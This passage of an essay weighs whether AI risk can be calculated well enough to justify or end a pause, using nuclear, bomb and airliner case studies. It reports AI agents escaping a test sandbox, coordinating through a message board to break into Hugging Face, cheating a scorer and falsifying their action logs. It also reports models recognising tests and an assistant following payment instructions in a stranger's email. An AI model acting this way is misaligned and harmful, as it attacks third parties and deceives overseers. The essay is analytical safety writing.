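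The rule also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. According to 80,000 Hours, safety testers found that Astra, the OpenAI model released in September 2026, could tell about half the time that it was being tested. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, those runs are no evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Discarding half of the 3,000 runs doubles the bound to 1 in 500, or 2,000 failures a day. Even that bound is optimistic, because it assumes the other 1,500 runs resemble real use.

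### When the calculation itself is wrong

A risk estimate comes from an argument, and the argument may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, wrote this out as a formula:

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

X is the catastrophe, and A means that the safety report's argument is sound. The report gives only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. A reader who wants P(X), the actual probability, also has to account for the possibility that the argument is unsound.

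In their example, a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument has a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. The possibility of a flaw then adds a one in a million chance of catastrophe, so the overall risk is about a thousand times the reported one. Their guess of 1 in 1,000 for a flaw may be too low. They cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received the scrutiny that the top ones do, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

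Ord and colleagues tested the idea on particle colliders, which some people feared might destroy the Earth. In 1999 physicists estimated the risk from one kind of accident at a collider in Brookhaven, New York, to be less than two in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps. A 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would mean a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere, far larger than the risk they reported. Experts missed a real flaw in the argument until the collider had been running for five years, when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed it. The physicists had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would have been alive to observe its destruction. The corrected estimate was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year, so the mistake did no harm.

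*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist who assessed the Large Hadron Collider later spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is reliable enough to support a number that small. A better approach is to add independent arguments. Physicists argued first that any black holes the collider made would evaporate, and second that stable ones would probably keep an electric charge, in which case their effects would already have been seen in nature. Their third argument was that the survival of old stars ruled out the remaining dangerous cases. If three independent arguments each had a 1 in 100 chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be 1 in a million.

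If a risk is estimated at 50%, a flaw in the assessment could mean the true risk is lower just as easily as higher, but an estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall. For the same reason, Ord and colleagues think the correction hardly matters when the estimated risk is already about 10%. This holds only if the argument is probably sound, and safety arguments for AI are new. Suppose an assessor certifies that a company is within the 1% monthly limit from the AI Futures Project's example. If there is a 10% chance that the assessment is flawed, and a 20% monthly risk if it is, the actual risk is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%, almost three times the limit, even though the company has a valid certificate.

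### The reactor safety study of 1975

The US government's Reactor Safety Study, usually called WASH-1400, was the first attempt to apply this method to whole nuclear power plants. A team led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen put the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Critics attacked the study for unsound comparisons with other risks, incomplete data, flawed calculations and too little review by outsiders, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*.

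A review group set up by the NRC under the physicist Harold Lewis reported in September 1978. The group praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible", as NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011) recounts, and objected to an executive summary that used "soothing tones" and left out the uncertainty. It also concluded that such a list of accidents can never be complete in the mathematical sense, and that analysts should instead try to show that whatever they have left out contributes little to the risk.

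In January 1979, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary. It also said it did not consider the study's overall risk figure reliable, in a passage quoted by the campaign group WISE International. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A valve had stuck open and let coolant escape. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks and operator error as major contributors to the risk of a meltdown. Official inquiries after the accident called for more risk assessment, and the method slowly returned to favour.

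The study was therefore good at finding weak points, but its estimate of total risk was not reliable enough to reassure the public, which is what the executive summary was used for. A ranking of weak points can be useful even when the probabilities are wrong by a factor of ten, as long as the errors don't change the order much. A total is not useful with errors that large, and any accident missing from the list makes it too low. Listing the right kinds of accident also did not prevent this one, because somebody still had to turn the finding into better instruments and training.

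### Igniting the atmosphere

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, came closest to finishing such a calculation for a global catastrophe. Some of its physicists worried that the heat of a nuclear explosion might set off fusion in the air and burn the whole atmosphere. Just before the first test in 1945, Enrico Fermi jokingly offered his colleagues a bet on whether the fire would destroy only New Mexico or the entire world. Hans Bethe had already calculated that such a fire was almost certainly impossible, according to The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?*

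In 1946, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote up the reasoning at the Los Alamos laboratory on whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere. A fusion reaction can spread through air only if fusing nitrogen nuclei release energy faster than the hot gas loses it. They assumed that the nitrogen reacted as readily as they thought possible, then compared the energy released with the energy that escapes as radiation. The losses were larger at every temperature. They still recommended more work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

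To work out whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere, physicists did not need a probability for each scenario, or even a list of scenarios. Anything that could ignite the air would have to do it by heating the air, and their calculation covered air at any temperature. The danger had a single mechanism, which depended on a few quantities that they could measure or deliberately overestimate, and nitrogen behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it.

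A calculation based on physics can still be wrong. In 1954, designers from the same laboratory predicted that the Castle Bravo bomb would yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15. As Ord and colleagues explain, their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. The bomb designers were trying to predict the actual yield, so an omission could make their estimate too high or too low, whereas the physicists studying the atmosphere had deliberately exaggerated the danger and still found a margin of safety.

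### Attempts to put a number on AI

In 2025 Tegmark, who is also president of the Future of Life Institute, proposed that AI companies calculate a comparable figure, the probability that people lose control of a very advanced AI. He and three MIT students, Joshua Engels, David Baek and Subhash Kantamneni, named it the Compton constant, after the Manhattan Project physicist Arthur Compton. Compton reportedly said he would have stopped work on the bomb if the chance of destroying the Earth had been above roughly three in a million. Tegmark put the Compton constant for an unrestrained AI race at more than 90%.

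The four researchers had models play games in which a weaker AI supervised a stronger one, for example by judging a debate or looking for malicious code. They measured how the supervisor's success fell as the gap in ability grew, then extrapolated to larger gaps. The results are evidence that some forms of supervision weaken, but they do not set an upper limit on the risk. Future systems may not follow a curve fitted to games between present ones, and a company could use safeguards that the games leave out. The proposal would still improve on present practice, because a company that had to publish its calculation would have to show the assumptions behind it.

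Most published figures for the risk of an AI catastrophe have no calculation behind them. People in the field call their personal estimates "p(doom)". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collected several, including 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, around 20% from Musk and 10–25% from Amodei, while LeCun considers such a catastrophe much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Hinton, whose own estimate is 10–20%, said that anyone giving such a number is "really just making a wild guess". Inside a laboratory, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), although almost nobody would board a plane with that chance of crashing. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* objects that such precise-looking claims distract from working out how a catastrophe would happen.

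A guess can still be useful. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching it. The engineers also had no large statistical trials, so they had to rely on judgement. When doing nothing is itself a choice, decision-makers cannot wait for better probabilities. This applies equally to continuing AI development and to pausing it. But the Challenger engineers could point to a particular part, a rubber seal that stiffened in the cold, and few estimates of p(doom) identify anything so specific.

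Researchers have made more progress on misuse, where a person does the harm and an AI system helps. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes expected harm as the common measure for cyberattacks and biological weapons. An analyst first chooses representative scenarios, then estimates how much harm would occur without AI and how much AI would add. The analyst then links parts of the estimate to test scores, so that a better score raises, say, the assumed success rate of an attack.

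Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 criminal groups each attempt 10 attacks a year, 5% succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The baseline harm is $50 million a year. If an AI model lets each group attempt 15 attacks and raises the success rate to 8%, the annual harm rises to $120 million, an increase of $70 million due to the model. A regulator could set a limit on that increase. The analyst would still have to justify inferring an 8% real-world success rate from the model's test score.

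*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) takes the missing values from a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. The researchers also tried language models as simulated experts, because human panels are slow and hard to scale. But simulated experts share training data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people who reached their views separately. The researchers call their work an "initial attempt" and describe risk management for frontier AI as a young science.

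*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) found few works that give explicit risk estimates for frontier AI, and no specific guidance on presenting them without hiding the uncertainty. One risk may include many interacting scenarios, so analysts who reduce it to a single score can stop too early. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* itself uses a different approach for AI that automates AI research, where there is no human criminal whose attempts an analyst could count. Researchers have therefore made the most progress in quantifying misuse and the least in quantifying loss of control, the danger that most worries supporters of a pause.

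Many official-looking assessments still rate risks in words instead of numbers. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates the evidence for misuse as strong and the actual harm as substantial, and describes another category as having potentially severe consequences. People can use such labels to set priorities, but they can't add them up and compare the total with a limit. Developers also do little to look for scenarios missing from their lists. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 0% for identifying unknown risks because its framework had no procedure for finding new kinds of danger before release.

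### How safe is safe enough?

Even a perfect risk calculation would not be enough to decide whether to proceed. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that safety engineers must first know how much risk society will accept, and that no legislature or international body has agreed on this for AI. They say technical experts should measure the risk and elected institutions should set the limit, but AI companies and safety organisations have been doing both.

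Heidy Khlaaf previously worked on safety at OpenAI and specialises in systems such as nuclear plants. In a WIRED feature summarised in Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*, she says people often discuss human extinction without quantifiable evidence, while concrete technical dangers need rigorous assessment. She and Myers West also point out that AI companies compare their technology to nuclear weapons, yet set aside the risk limits that engineers developed for nuclear technology.

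Those limits came partly from Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project. He suggested that nuclear power should expose a person to at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year, about the level people accept in ordinary life, and that designers should aim much lower. The AI Futures Project's example limit, a 1% monthly risk of AI takeover, comes to about 11% a year. If a takeover killed everyone, each person's annual risk of death at that limit would be more than a thousand times Starr's maximum.

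However, Starr's figure cannot be applied directly to AI because it is an individual risk. Engineers treat societal risk, the chance of one event with many deaths, separately. A technology that kills one person in 10,000 every year and one that has a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of killing everybody give each individual the same risk in the first year, but only the second can end humanity. A public that accepted the first could reasonably refuse the second. Khlaaf and Myers West are right that choosing between such limits is a political decision, but their complaint about missing evidence applies to reassuring claims as well as alarming ones, since a company with no quantified estimate of extinction risk has not shown that the risk is low.

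### Fully calculated, bounded and adequately assessed

A risk is fully calculated when analysts have listed every scenario, given each one a justified probability and severity, and combined them without error. Lewis's group thought that listing every scenario was impossible even for a reactor, which has a fixed design and one purpose. A complete list is not a reasonable expectation for a general-purpose AI model, because users keep finding new things to do with it, so a pause that lasted until the risk was fully calculated would be permanent.

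A risk is bounded when there is good reason to believe that it is below some limit, whatever the details turn out to be. The ignition calculation bounded the risk of igniting the atmosphere, and a run of successful tests bounds the risk of ordinary failures under the tested conditions. Engineers may be able to bound parts of the danger from AI. For example, a model with no network connection cannot send a file over the internet, however clever it is. That bound no longer holds once someone connects the model, and it doesn't cover what the model could persuade its users to do.

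A risk is adequately assessed when the evidence is good enough for the decision being made. That requires a stated limit on acceptable risk, an estimate that accounts for the chance that it is wrong, a search for missing scenarios, and a check of the work by people outside the company. The evidence must be stronger when the possible harm is greater, as the 2023 letter asked, and when the harm is harder to reverse. The same evidence might therefore justify a small trial but be far too weak to justify a worldwide release. Honest assessors could still disagree about whether the evidence is good enough, and the outcome would then depend on who has the burden of proof.

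## Can the risks of a complex system be foreseen?

Opponents of a pause often rely on a general claim about complex technology. Written out as an argument, it has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Many harms come from interactions among a system's parts, or between the system and its users, rather than from one bad part.
2. The possible interactions are too numerous for anyone to list beforehand.
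3. So some harms will appear only when people put the system into operation.

The first premise is well supported. Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, told an industry audience that more and more accidents happen "even though nothing failed", according to the trade magazine Control. She blamed system design and interactions between components, and thought software was making the problem worse. For example, an AI assistant that can read a person's email and make payments may follow payment instructions in a stranger's email, even though every part of the system is working as designed.

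The second premise follows from counting. A system with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs of parts, 161,700 groups of three and almost 4 million groups of four, not including combinations that involve users. But people can sometimes rule out a harm without listing the ways it might happen, as the Los Alamos physicists did when they ruled out that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. The conclusion therefore needs a further premise, that no analysis, simulation or small trial would reveal the interactions missing from the list. It also depends on how much detail foresight requires. An engineer can foresee that some pipe in a plant will leak without knowing which pipe, when, or what else will be broken that day.

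### Three Mile Island as a normal accident

The sociologist Charles Perrow wrote a paper for the presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident and came to think that nobody could have prevented it. In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), he called it a "normal accident", meaning that nuclear plants are the kind of system in which such an accident is bound to happen at some plant at some time. He developed the idea in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*.

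Perrow's theory depends on two properties, defined in a *Book Review* written for a university course. A system has interactive complexity if separate failures, including failures in the backups, can combine unexpectedly. It has tight coupling if trouble in one part quickly affects the others, leaving people little time to diagnose it. In Perrow's scheme, a dam is tightly coupled but simple, and a university is complex but loosely coupled. He expected normal accidents in systems with both properties.

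At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the plant's steam generators stopped, probably because about a cupful of water had leaked from a seal and caused a false signal. Emergency pumps started, but maintenance workers had closed the valves in front of them two days earlier, and a repair tag hid one of the two lights that showed the valves were closed. Heat could no longer leave the reactor, so the pressure rose and a relief valve opened, as it should, but then stuck open. A control room light indicated that the valve had closed, because the light responded to the command to close and not to the valve's position. According to the *Book Review*, all of this happened within thirteen seconds.

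No gauge measured the water over the reactor core, so the operators judged it from the level in a connected tank, the pressurizer, according to NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*. A full pressurizer normally meant the core was covered, but with the valve stuck open, the pressurizer was filling while the core was losing water. The operators had learned never to let the tank fill completely, so they cut back the emergency cooling. The valve stayed open for 140 minutes and let out about a third of the coolant. Each fault was minor by itself, and the operators' response would have been reasonable if the core had been covered, as they believed.

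Some engineers had foreseen almost exactly what happened at Three Mile Island. In 1977 Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, described the same sequence of events in a report, including the operators' mistake. The NRC received the report that November, and the reactor's builder, Babcock & Wilcox, the next April. The builder replied two months before the accident that it had already considered these matters. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the cooling. This did no damage because the plant was running at about 9% of capacity. An engineer who investigated wrote a memo urging Babcock & Wilcox to warn its other customers. The memo went from office to office until after the Three Mile Island accident, when the company quickly sent the warning.

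Perrow knew all this and still thought that nobody could have prevented the accident. Power companies were sending the NRC about 2,000 reports of safety-related events a year, and nobody could tell which ones mattered until afterwards. Hopkins disagreed, arguing in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (2001) that poor management, especially of information, explains the accident well, and that Perrow's theory fits few other accidents. The Davis-Besse memo supports Hopkins. It concerned one mistake that operators had already made, and the remedy was a letter to a limited number of plants. Perrow's point about the volume of warnings explains why people missed this one, but it doesn't show that they were bound to miss it.

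Perrow also predicted about sixteen more serious accidents or near accidents in five years, but this forecast is hard to check without agreement on what counts as a near accident.

### Organisations that rarely have accidents

Other researchers asked why some organisations that do dangerous work have so few accidents. A group at Berkeley studied air traffic control, flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers, and Pacific Gas and Electric's electricity grid, including the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. *Working in Practice But Not in Theory* (La Porte and Consolini, 1991) reported that these organisations ran complex, tightly coupled technology far more reliably than existing theory predicted. Such organisations became known as high-reliability organisations.

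Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, thought aircraft carriers were the most extreme case because their crews try to be both safe and fast in the least stable environment. They accepted that accidents in such systems usually do look normal, but were interested in the exceptions. A researcher quoted in *Organizing for Reliability* recalled that scholars had assumed groups learn by trial and error, and so were curious about groups that might not get another trial after their first error. The best of these groups had different lines of authority for routine work, busy periods and emergencies.

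Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, doubted that these findings help much with complex, high-risk systems. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) had already criticised both schools, partly for confusing reliability with safety. A component is reliable if it does what its designers specified, so the email assistant that pays a stranger is reliable but unsafe. Air traffic controllers and grid operators also had decades to learn which combinations of events are dangerous, whereas AI companies replace their leading models within months. The Berkeley research is good evidence that an organisation can run a complex system with few accidents once it knows the system well, but weaker evidence that it can do so with a new system.

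### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a related problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. When a technology is new, people can change it cheaply but know little about its effects. By the time they know the effects, businesses and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. In AI, this shift can happen suddenly. A company can delete a model that exists only on its own servers, but once it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network), anyone can copy them and nobody can recall every copy.

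Supporters of a pause can cite the dilemma as a reason to act while control is still easy, and opponents as a reason to expect early rules to be poorly targeted. Collingridge recommended keeping decisions reversible so that people could correct mistakes they discovered later. He may have been too pessimistic about early knowledge. Public health scientists warned in the 1920s that leaded petrol would poison the public, yet the United States did not completely ban it for road vehicles until 1996. People knew enough to act in that case, and waiting to learn more made the harm worse.

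### What developers can predict about a model

Developers can predict one result of a training run very well. The loss is a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and it falls along a smooth curve as compute grows. Researchers call the formula for this curve a scaling law, and a common version is

L(C) = a·C^(−b) + c

Here L is the loss, C is compute, and a, b and c are constants that researchers estimate from small training runs. No amount of compute can bring the loss below c. If b is 0.05, for example, using ten times as much compute removes about 11% of the loss above c. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth as much compute.

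It is hard to tell from a model's loss whether it can do a particular job. Suppose a job has 50 steps, a single error ruins it, and errors are independent. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes the job 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, of the time. If its accuracy per step rises to 99%, it finishes about 61% of the time. To anyone who measured only finished jobs, the ability would seem to appear suddenly, although the model had improved gradually. A developer who had measured single steps could have predicted the jump, but only if they had thought of testing for that job.

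Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated what AI systems can do. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and people with strong forecasting records when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. The experts expected it around 2030, and the others around 2035. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. OpenAI's engineers also underestimated their agents in 2026. They tested the isolated environment for their cybersecurity evaluations and judged it sound, but the agents got out.

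These failures don't prove that AI abilities are unpredictable, because forecasters who keep missing in the same direction can adjust for it, for example by expecting each ability sooner. But that adjustment improves only the predicted dates of abilities people have already thought of.

### Why a failed test proves little

A model that completes a task once under fair conditions can do the task, but a failure may mean either that it lacks the ability or that the tester gave it poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools. In 2024 METR reviewed about 150 failures by an agent built on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and estimated that general improvements, such as further training or better supporting software, could plausibly fix around half. In a small experiment, METR's staff removed one type of error by hand from ten failed attempts, and the agent then succeeded in four.

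Even a passing result needs checking, because the model may have cheated. In the evaluation that led to the break-in at Hugging Face, agents had to exploit a particular software weakness and retrieve a hidden code as proof. Some worked out the code another way. According to METR, OpenAI's scoring software did not check how agents got the code, so these agents could have passed without showing the skill being tested.

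A clean test result is weaker evidence of safety if the model can recognise that it is being tested. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tester thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous tendency, and that a test would reveal the tendency, if present, 90% of the time. A clean result lowers the chance to 2.4%. If the model recognises half of such tests and behaves well whenever it does, the test would reveal the tendency only 45% of the time, and a clean result lowers the chance only to 12%. If the model recognises every test, a clean result leaves the chance at 20%.

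Recognising a test does not always make a model behave well, though. During the Hugging Face incident, the agents often reasoned in writing about how the scoring software would judge them, and they behaved worse as a result. They had read the public description of the evaluation and wrongly concluded that the scorer would inspect their methods, so many kept looking for ways to disguise their cheating after they had the right answer. METR found that at least 20% of the agents it studied showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and that about 7% falsified some entries, all in small trials. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, added in a summary that the agents only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people rather than the scorer.

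### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using an evaluation called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software weaknesses. It switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do at full strength. The agents were supposed to work alone and without the internet, but they found a way to leave one another messages through a shared internal service and got online. They then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other companies and researchers, to learn how to beat the test.

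METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined the attack, whereas Townhall reported more than a thousand hackers. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attacking agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code. OpenAI's security staff noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack.

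Researchers had long known about both kinds of behaviour behind the break-in. AI systems have found unintended ways to score well for at least a decade. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) mentions a well-known example in which a program playing a boat-racing game kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing the race. Agents had also escaped from test environments before. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Anthropic had described agents breaking out to cheat on tasks, and that METR had documented dozens more cases of misbehaviour across the major companies. Anyone who followed this work could have predicted that some agent would eventually leave its test environment to look for answers.

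OpenAI called the attack the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking others without authorisation. METR found that the agents divided up the work and developed rules for sharing equipment. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Others risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to gather information for the group. Some refused to take part, but 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, and more than 90% of those soon joined it.

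METR concluded that the group reached several results that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, so testing the agents one at a time would probably have missed this danger. This evidence is limited because the investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which they described as often unreliable, to read the records. They also found it hard to tell how much cooperation helped the agents and how much it distracted them.

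OpenAI described the incident as a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", which included impossible tasks, agents that kept working for a very long time, and messages that drew other agents away from their assignments. This resembles Perrow's description of several ordinary faults combining badly. Of the evaluation's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among these. Agents allowed more reasoning were also more likely to join the board, so an evaluation that allowed less reasoning might have shown much less of the problem.

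But "rare and unexpected" is hard to accept given what OpenAI had already seen. On 8 May an agent with an impossible task tried to get online through the same internal service, and on 12 May another left a note there asking other agents for a missing file. In late May an internal team noticed messages and forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the message board, but the responders on duty decided they did not need to stop the evaluation. When the service crashed on 4 July, the leaders of the response did not realise what the board meant. Staff rebuilt the service and then restarted the evaluations on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

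The incident therefore fits Hopkins's account of Three Mile Island better than Perrow's. The plant's operators had seconds before the faults combined, whereas OpenAI had two months. OpenAI also had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags dangerous plans, but was not running it on these evaluations. It estimates that the version it had by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This estimate may be too favourable, since engineers had improved the software using lessons from the incident. Even so, the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing, and a person reading the right records in June could have understood the danger without predicting its full scale.

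### What this means for a pause

If some harms appear only in operation, a pause that lasts until every harm is foreseen will never end. Supporters of a pause can instead ask for an upper bound on the risk. They can also let researchers keep testing existing models, which would reveal many interactions without anyone training a more powerful system.

The claim that some harms appear only in operation is also a problem for people who would rather build and test in stages. If it is true, one of those harms might be irreversible, and there is no guarantee that a smaller, similar harm will come first. Testing in stages is a safe way to learn only if warnings arrive before the irreversible harm and somebody recognises them in time. At OpenAI the warnings came early and staff saw several of them, but the evaluations continued. Hugging Face was fortunate that the agents were mainly trying to find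 out how a test would be scored, since an attacker with a worse aim could have done far more damage with the same access.

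## The argument for assessing risk step by step

People who would rather learn about AI by building and testing it in stages rely on five premises, though few of them state all five:

1. People learn about a technology's hazards mainly by building and using it.
2. The first harms are small enough to survive.
3. Somebody notices these harms and traces them to their cause.
4. Lessons from one system also apply to the next, more powerful one.
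5. Developers and governments act on the lessons before a later system does worse harm.

If all five premises are true, the lessons from each stage make the next one safer, and a pause would keep people from learning them. But the argument depends on all five. If each had a 90% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all five were true would be only 59%. Those odds might be acceptable for a chatbot that sometimes gives bad advice, but not for a technology that might kill everyone.

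### Trial and error before AI

The fullest defence of this approach, Aaron Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety* (1988), predates today's AI. Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley, compared two strategies for dealing with danger. Anticipation means predicting and preventing dangers before they do damage. Resilience means coping with dangers once they appear and learning from them. A government that forbids the sale of a risky drug is using anticipation, whereas a drug industry that can quickly develop treatments for new diseases makes a society more resilient.

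Wildavsky opposed what he called "trial without error", the demand that nobody try anything until they are sure it will do no harm. The economist David Pearce had proposed something similar, that nobody should introduce a technology before solving the problems it creates. Wildavsky thought people should look at the net benefit instead, because things that do harm often provide safety too. For example, Contemporary Thinkers, a website on political thought, explains that if regulators ban a slightly toxic chemical with a long record of use, manufacturers might replace it with one that people know much less about. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter to *American Scientist* written four days after the Three Mile Island accident, Wildavsky (1979) denied that the accident had refuted his view that taking no risks is the greatest risk of all.

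Wildavsky allowed exceptions to trial and error. According to Short (1990), in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, he preferred anticipation when people can predict what is coming and know what to do about it. Neither is true of advanced AI, so this rule favours trial and error. But Wildavsky and Weiner (1978), in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, had also argued that if the slightest error could spread through a whole system and cause a catastrophe, people need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover. People who fear losing control of AI think it is this kind of case, so they can cite Wildavsky too, although his admirers usually cite him against regulation. For example, the think tank AEI (2024) used his book to criticise SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill that the governor vetoed, for assuming that a government committee could choose the right safety measures.

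### How the argument reached AI

OpenAI calls its version iterative deployment, which means releasing a series of increasingly powerful systems and learning from each. The company's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, a month before the pause letter, explains why. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, was OpenAI's term for AI that is generally smarter than people.) The company wanted to avoid situations in which developers have only "one shot to get it right", and to give governments and the public time to adapt. It also noted that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, which made planning without experience difficult. *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), which OpenAI published two weeks after the pause letter, added that laboratory work could not reveal every way people would use or abuse the company's products.

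By 2025, OpenAI was basing its policy of iterative deployment on the claim that AI progresses in a series of steps. If AGI arrived in one sudden leap, earlier systems would teach developers little about it. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company used to expect such a leap but now expects developers to be able to make each system safe by learning from the one before. It gives the decision to withhold GPT-2, a 2019 language model, as an example of the company's earlier thinking. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, replied that the company had released GPT-2 in stages and so was already practising iterative deployment, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. OpenAI can therefore be cautious about a release and still learn from it.

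OpenAI has also said that the policy has limits, and in its view step-by-step assessment is partly a way to find out when to stop. In 2023 it wrote that it would change its plans significantly if the dangers of deployment came to outweigh the benefits. Its later *AI progress and recommendations* said that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to control them. OpenAI also hoped that studying existing systems would help people decide whether the whole field should slow down as AI came close to improving itself. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* calls for an organisation that could coordinate such a slowdown when needed.

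In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society over decades because businesses had to build products and reorganise their work before they could benefit. They think AI's risks, like its benefits, come mainly from its use rather than its development. If adoption is slow, people have time to correct mistakes even when the models improve quickly.

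Narayanan and Kapoor think that risk analysis and precaution suit AI poorly, because its risks are hard to determine before deployment. They propose resilience instead, which they take to include preparing before any harm occurs. They recommend early warning systems, compulsory incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and better AI tools for defenders against cyberattacks. They reject nonproliferation, their term for attempts to limit who can have powerful AI, because a leak or a cheaper training method could defeat those limits and leave society unprepared.

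### The Comet airliner

The de Havilland Comet, the world's first commercial jet airliner, entered service in May 1952. Its designers knew that pressurising the cabin on every flight would cause metal fatigue, in which repeated loads start small cracks and make them grow. They repeatedly pressurised a test fuselage and found the first cracks after 18,000 cycles, each representing one flight. They concluded from this that a Comet could safely make more than 10,000 flights, according to the Failure Knowledge Database, a Japanese collection of engineering accidents.

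On 10 January 1954, a Comet broke up over the Mediterranean near Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline grounded its Comets but resumed flights on 23 March without knowing the cause. On 8 April another Comet broke up near Naples, killing all 21 people aboard. Four days later, British officials withdrew the aircraft's certificate of airworthiness, which took every Comet out of passenger service.

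Investigators then built a water tank around the fuselage of another Comet and pumped water in and out of the cabin to imitate flights. Water hardly compresses, so a rupture would be much less violent than with air, as the FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* explains. By 24 June the cabin had burst at the corner of a hatch window after 3,060 flights (1,230 real and 1,830 simulated), about a sixth of the number the designers' test had suggested. By the end of August, salvage crews had recovered 70% of the Elba aircraft, which also showed signs of fatigue, according to Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety*.

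Before the fatigue test, the Comet's designers had put the same fuselage under much more pressure than it would undergo in flight, to prove its strength. This was a mistake, because it stretched the metal around the openings and made it more resistant to cracking than the metal in ordinary Comets. Although they were testing for the right danger, the test overstated how well ordinary Comets would resist it.

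Recovery was possible because each failure destroyed only one aircraft. The others could be grounded, and investigators could test an almost identical one until it failed in the same way. Metal fatigue also works the same way from one design to the next, so engineers could apply the lesson to later aircraft. De Havilland went on building redesigned Comets until 1964. But the decisive work took place while no Comet was carrying passengers, so in this case learning by trial and error included a moratorium. The 21 people on the second aircraft died because flights had resumed after the first grounding before anyone understood the problem.

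### Learning from tests and from use

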